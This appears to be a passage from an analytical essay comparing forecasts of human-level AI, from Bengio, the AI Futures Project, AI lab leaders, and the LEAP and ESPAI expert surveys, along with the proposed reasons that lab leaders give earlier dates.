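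In 2023 he gave The New Yorker Radio Hour a different starting point. He said most AI researchers had expected something like ChatGPT's competence in 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. If ChatGPT had only moved that schedule forward by 10 to 20 years, human-level AI would still have been 30 to 40 years off. His new range is much shorter, so he must also have concluded that less work remained after ChatGPT than he had thought.

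*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (Bengio, 2023), which he presented to a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July, gives the earlier horizon as "a few decades and a century". All three versions are recollections from after the change, and people often misremember what they used to believe, so the size of his revision is uncertain. His estimate did shorten, however, since five years was below even the shortest of the earlier horizons.

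By January 2026 he was describing outcomes that ranged from AI performing most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology meets unforeseen limits, according to Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026). He seems to have kept his shortest estimate at about five years, as in 2023, and set no upper limit.

### Why "5 to 20 years" is not a 50% date

Bengio's 90% range can't be compared directly with the researchers' 2047, because it shows where he puts nearly all the probability but not his median.

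If he split the remaining 10% evenly, with 5% before 2028 and 5% after 2043, and the distribution is symmetrical, his 50% date is about 2036. With the same split, if he thinks in proportions, so that half his central guess of ten years is as likely as double it, the date is 2033. Other distributions would give other dates, and he may not have had one in mind.

The range still shows how far he was from his colleagues. On the same even split, he gave human-level AI a 95% chance by 2043, while the researchers who answered AI Impacts' survey that October gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) less than a 50% chance by then. The different definitions may explain part of the gap, since his testimony defines human-level AI as matching or beating people on *most* cognitive tasks, while HLMI requires every task.

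### What Bengio said about LeCun

In his Senate testimony, Bengio said that he, Hinton and LeCun, the three winners of the award, had all revised their estimates and now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades.

The evidence for LeCun is second-hand, and it shouldn't count as a third revision alongside Hinton's and Bengio's. According to the same testimony, the three disagreed about how much was missing. Hinton believed the necessary ingredients were probably already known, whereas Bengio and LeCun thought AI still lacked parts of reasoning. Bengio added that his own research made him think a breakthrough could be close, but he didn't attribute that view to LeCun. LeCun has long argued in public that language models alone won't lead to human-level AI, and he could accept "a couple of decades" as plausible without having changed his estimate much.

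Bengio told The New Yorker Radio Hour that he and Hinton took the opposite view from LeCun on the future risk of losing control of AI.

### Forecasters who moved both ways

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has moved its dates both earlier and later, and explained why each time. It is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), a scenario in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. The team's median dates were later than the title suggests. *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and that other members' medians were later in the decade or in the early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still thought it was the single most likely year.

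In December 2025 they moved their dates later again. A new model, described in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had, largely because they now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Progress was also slower than the scenario had predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the measurable quantities were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%.

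The dates began to move closer in April 2026. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. This time they were forecasting the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. They relied mainly on measurements by METR, an independent evaluator, of the length of coding tasks AI can complete, based on how long a person would need. They had thought this length was doubling every five and a half months, but now estimated four months (Kokotajlo) or four and a half (Lifland). Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He had thought an Automated Coder would need to complete tasks that would take a person three years, and he lowered this to one year.

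A much larger change followed on 10 November. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from this, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. They had moved their dates later in December 2025 because they assumed that AI would add little speed until it could do all the coding, an assumption that now looked wrong.

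All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. This is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their simplest methods extend recent trends in a line or a curve, and mostly give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors, but doubted that any would overturn the conclusion.

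In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that estimates should move earlier but worries that some people are moving theirs too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also thinks many of the new dates are late corrections, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months before METR confirmed it.

Metaculus lists the AI Futures Project's November update among the key factors on its strict question, so its forecasts are not independent of the project's. But the Metaculus median was still April 2030. Some of the difference between the two forecasts must come from the question's robotics requirement, which an AI that only does research would not have to meet.

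## Lab leaders and researchers since 2023, and the gap between them

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its date for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027, almost two years after some heads of AI companies had named dates that early.

### What the lab leaders predicted

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute collected these predictions to compare them with those of its own expert panel.

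| Who | When | Milestone | Date | How firmly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | End of 2025 | "increasingly likely" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 | "will" |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI, with no definition | By January 2029, the end of Donald Trump's term | "probably" |
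| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | AI with all the cognitive abilities of humans | 2030 to 2035, possibly the early end | "maybe" |

The institute summarizes lab leaders as expecting human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. But Hassabis, who runs one of the three leading labs, gives a range that starts in 2030. His estimate is three to nine years later than Amodei's.

None of the four gave a 50% date. Altman's "probably" implies a chance above one half, so his 50% date should fall somewhat before January 2029. Amodei's is harder to infer. *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025) quotes him as saying that the milestone "could come as early as 2026", a much weaker claim than the one in the table. Musk's first deadline has passed, and even the independent forecasters with the earliest estimates still put a superhuman AI researcher in the future.

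The four statements were made within nine months of each other, so they can't show whether these people shortened their estimates after ChatGPT or had always expected AGI early. 80,000 Hours judged that company leaders expected AGI within two to five years and appeared to have shortened their estimates recently. They can't all have shortened them by much, though. Anyone who already expected AGI by 2030 when the 2022 researcher survey took place could have shortened their estimate by at most eight years, while the researchers' estimate shortened by 13 years between that survey and the next.

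### What LEAP's experts expect

The institute's panel is the best recent source for the other side of the comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP; Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts who make forecasts every month: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer. Because the same people return, LEAP can directly measure how their views change, which ESPAI cannot.

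The panel gave dates for AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as an AI system on sale to customers that meets two conditions:

- in every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (by 2025 standards) on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks
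- running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor

Panelists first estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median year of 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three quarters before 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

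The experts' median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they gave a median probability of 80%. If it does, the chance that it has come by 2050 is 50%, so the overall chance by that year is 80% of 50%, or 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the chance that assumes arrival this century reaches 62.5%. That is halfway between the median and the upper quartile, which correspond to 2050 and 2065, so the date is about 2057. The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and 60% by 2065. These figures are approximate because the institute took the median of each answer separately, and the person with the median probability may not be the one with the median year.

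The panelists' date may also be later than the one they would give for AGI itself, because a majority might take years to agree that a system meets the definition, especially if it fails in a few unusual occupations. The standard is also somewhat unclear, because a footnote to the results describes AGI as beating *top* human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work, which is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

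For an earlier LEAP result, panelists estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress as the best match for 2030. In that scenario, AI outcompetes any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The institute first reported the answer, 23%, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030, and later corrected its wording. Someone certain that rapid progress would not happen could have given nearly the same answer if they expected a quarter of the panel to disagree.

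### Signs of movement within the panel

LEAP has asked its panelists twice about AI's impact by 2040, though it has not yet published two rounds of AGI dates. Panelists place AI on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among those who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one point of their first answer. The experts had therefore moved slightly towards the lab leaders' view of AI's importance.

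The superforecasters' larger shift continues a longer trend. In the 2022 tournament they were more cautious than the experts, and in LEAP's first three rounds they almost always predicted less progress where the two groups clearly differed. By spring 2026 their AGI date was slightly earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

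LEAP's forecasts of particular achievements, like those in the researcher surveys, have tended to lag behind events. In 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in September 2026. In spring 2026, the experts predicted that by the end of the year the best AI would manage tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80% success. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours. Both forecasts underestimated the pace of progress, as the lab leaders would expect, but they don't show that 2057 is wrong.

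### How wide the gap is

Lab leaders don't answer these surveys as a group, so there is no matching series of 50% dates for calculating the gap. As an invented example, suppose a lab leader named 2028 in 2022 and never changed that date. The year 2028 is midway between Amodei's later year and the end of Altman's period.

| Survey | Experts' 50% date | Experts' years remaining | Leader's years remaining | Gap in calendar years | Ratio of years remaining |
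|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 6 | 32 | 6.3 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 5 | 19 | 4.8 |
| LEAP 2026 | about 2057 | 31 | 2 | about 29 | about 15 |

For this leader, the gap narrowed by 13 years between the first two surveys. Real leaders may have moved their dates too, but keeping the gap the same would have required moving them 13 years earlier. Anyone whose 2022 date was before 2036 would then have been saying in 2023 that AGI had already arrived, so the gap in calendar years must have narrowed for all leaders with dates that early.

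The ratio of the researchers' wait to a leader's did not have to narrow. The researchers' wait fell by 37%, so the ratio would have stayed about the same for a leader who cut a ten-year wait to about six. The ratio also becomes unstable as the earlier date approaches. If the researchers had stuck to 2047 and a leader to 2028, it would have risen from 4.8 in 2023 to 10.5 in 2026.

LEAP's date of 2057 is well after those the lab leaders actually gave in 2025. It is 30 years later than Amodei's 2027, 28 years later than the end of Altman's period, and 22 to 27 years later than Hassabis's range. The table shows the gap widening from 19 years to 29 since 2023, but this is probably an artefact of changing surveys.

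LEAP's experts differ from ESPAI's. Fewer than half of them are computer scientists or work in industry, while everyone in ESPAI had published at a leading AI venue. The milestones also differ. LEAP's leaves out physical work and allows AI to cost more than people, which should make its date earlier than the one for ESPAI's high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). But it also requires a commercial product and the agreement of a majority, which should make the date later.

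The method of combining answers matters at least as much. ESPAI's 2047 comes from averaging the respondents' curves, while the institute reports medians. LEAP's 2057 is ten years later than ESPAI's 2047 but 16 years earlier than the 2073 from Adamczewski's reanalysis. Whether estimates have moved earlier or later since 2023 therefore depends on which analysis of the 2023 survey one accepts.

### Academia against industry

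Press reports tend to describe the disagreement as one between companies and universities. The surveys give that description little support.

Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers from both industry and academia. In 2023, people in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the sample leaned towards academia. If industry researchers expected HLMI sooner, this would have made the combined date too late. However, most of the personal characteristics the team checked had no statistically significant link with the answers. For timing, the clear exception was where people took their first degree. Time in the field and number of citations made no significant difference.

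The Forecasting Research Institute likewise found no systematic differences between LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists in its first three rounds. It compared the groups' forecasts in pairs across questions about AI progress, and 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant. Chance alone would produce about 20, so a few of the differences may be real, but they formed no clear pattern. The published highlights of the 2026 round don't break down the AGI dates by type of expert.

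Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry panelists worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, though. That is too few to rule out a moderate difference between those companies' staff and everyone else.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this, because its respondents included employees of the organisations behind the most capable models, as well as academic economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public. Forecasts varied more within these groups than between them. The median respondent in every group expected significant advances in AI by 2030, but economic growth of only 2.5% a year and a small decline in the share of adults in the labour force. The median employee's forecast was evidently far milder than Amodei's warning in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10% to 20% within one to five years.

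A lab employee could share Amodei's date for AGI and still expect offices to change slowly. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they expected very capable AI to affect it differently, and less because they expected that AI at different times.

Early dates are also common outside the labs. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees, who were leaders in that field and in AI safety, by what year AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. The median among the 59 who agreed to share their answers was 2033, and half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. That includes physical jobs, and some respondents said they would have given earlier dates for computer work alone. Even so,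 the group's median was 24 years earlier than LEAP's unconditional date, which came from a survey about three months later.

These respondents were not a neutral sample, because the organisers chose whom to invite and people who think AGI is a century away seldom make a career of preventing its dangers. Some may also work at AI companies. But their answers, like Hinton's and Bengio's views, show that some people who don't run labs also expect AGI soon. The divide seems to depend less on where people work than on whether they expect current progress to continue or accelerate, or to meet serious obstacles.

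### Doubts about the method

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Barfield cites the survey as a sign that most academics side with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, in his doubts about language models.

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 67% of them from academia. They could choose which topics to answer, and only 31% answered the questions on AI with physical bodies, for example, so the 76% figure may be based on far fewer than 475 people.

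The question was about method, not dates. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one more idea, and expects someone to find it by 2030, would have given the same answer as the doubters. Bengio held roughly this position in 2023. Labs can also change their methods, and a lab leader's date allows for everything the company might try. The result does count against early dates that depend on scaling alone.

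### Why the lab leaders' dates are earlier

The most common explanation is financial incentive. Kristian Kersting, an AI researcher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, told Barfield that companies have made large investments that "have to pay off". He argues that warnings about AI's dangers serve the same purpose, because they present the company as the only safe owner of the technology. An early date does help a lab raise funds. But Amodei and Hassabis both need to fund expensive research, and their dates differ by years. Meta was spending heavily on AI while LeCun publicly doubted the field's main method. The incentive probably affects how confidently leaders speak in public, but it can't explain why people with no financial stake give similar dates.

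Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a research programme on AI's future at Cambridge, suggested to Barfield that the difference may begin with career choice. People who are optimistic about current techniques are more likely to join a company that is betting on them. This selection effect would exist even if everyone were sincere, and it should be strongest among founders, who staked their careers on the idea before most people took it seriously. But ordinary lab employees should then also give earlier dates than other experts, and the surveys have so far found little sign of that. The effect also doesn't show who is right, since sceptics have had equally good reasons to stay in universities.

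The gap may also exist because the lab leaders have thought about the question more. Few of ESPAI's respondents in 2023 had thought a great deal about timing. As a rough check on their answers, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the distance to human level their own area had covered during their time in it, and extended that rate in a straight line. On that basis, the median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years respondents gave for HLMI, although one area reaching human level is a much smaller achievement than machines doing every task. LEAP is a better test of whether thinking more matters, because its panelists make forecasts every month and wrote 1.7 million words of explanation in the first three rounds. They still arrived at dates decades later than the lab leaders', so lack of thought can't be the main reason for the gap.

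Lab leaders also see models before the public does. 80,000 Hours gives this as a reason not to dismiss them, and adds that they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. Seeing a model a few months early can't by itself justify a date 30 years earlier than other people's, but it could if it revealed that progress was speeding up, because a small change in the rate can bring a distant date much closer. METR confirmed such an acceleration in November 2026, about six months after LEAP's experts gave their AGI dates.
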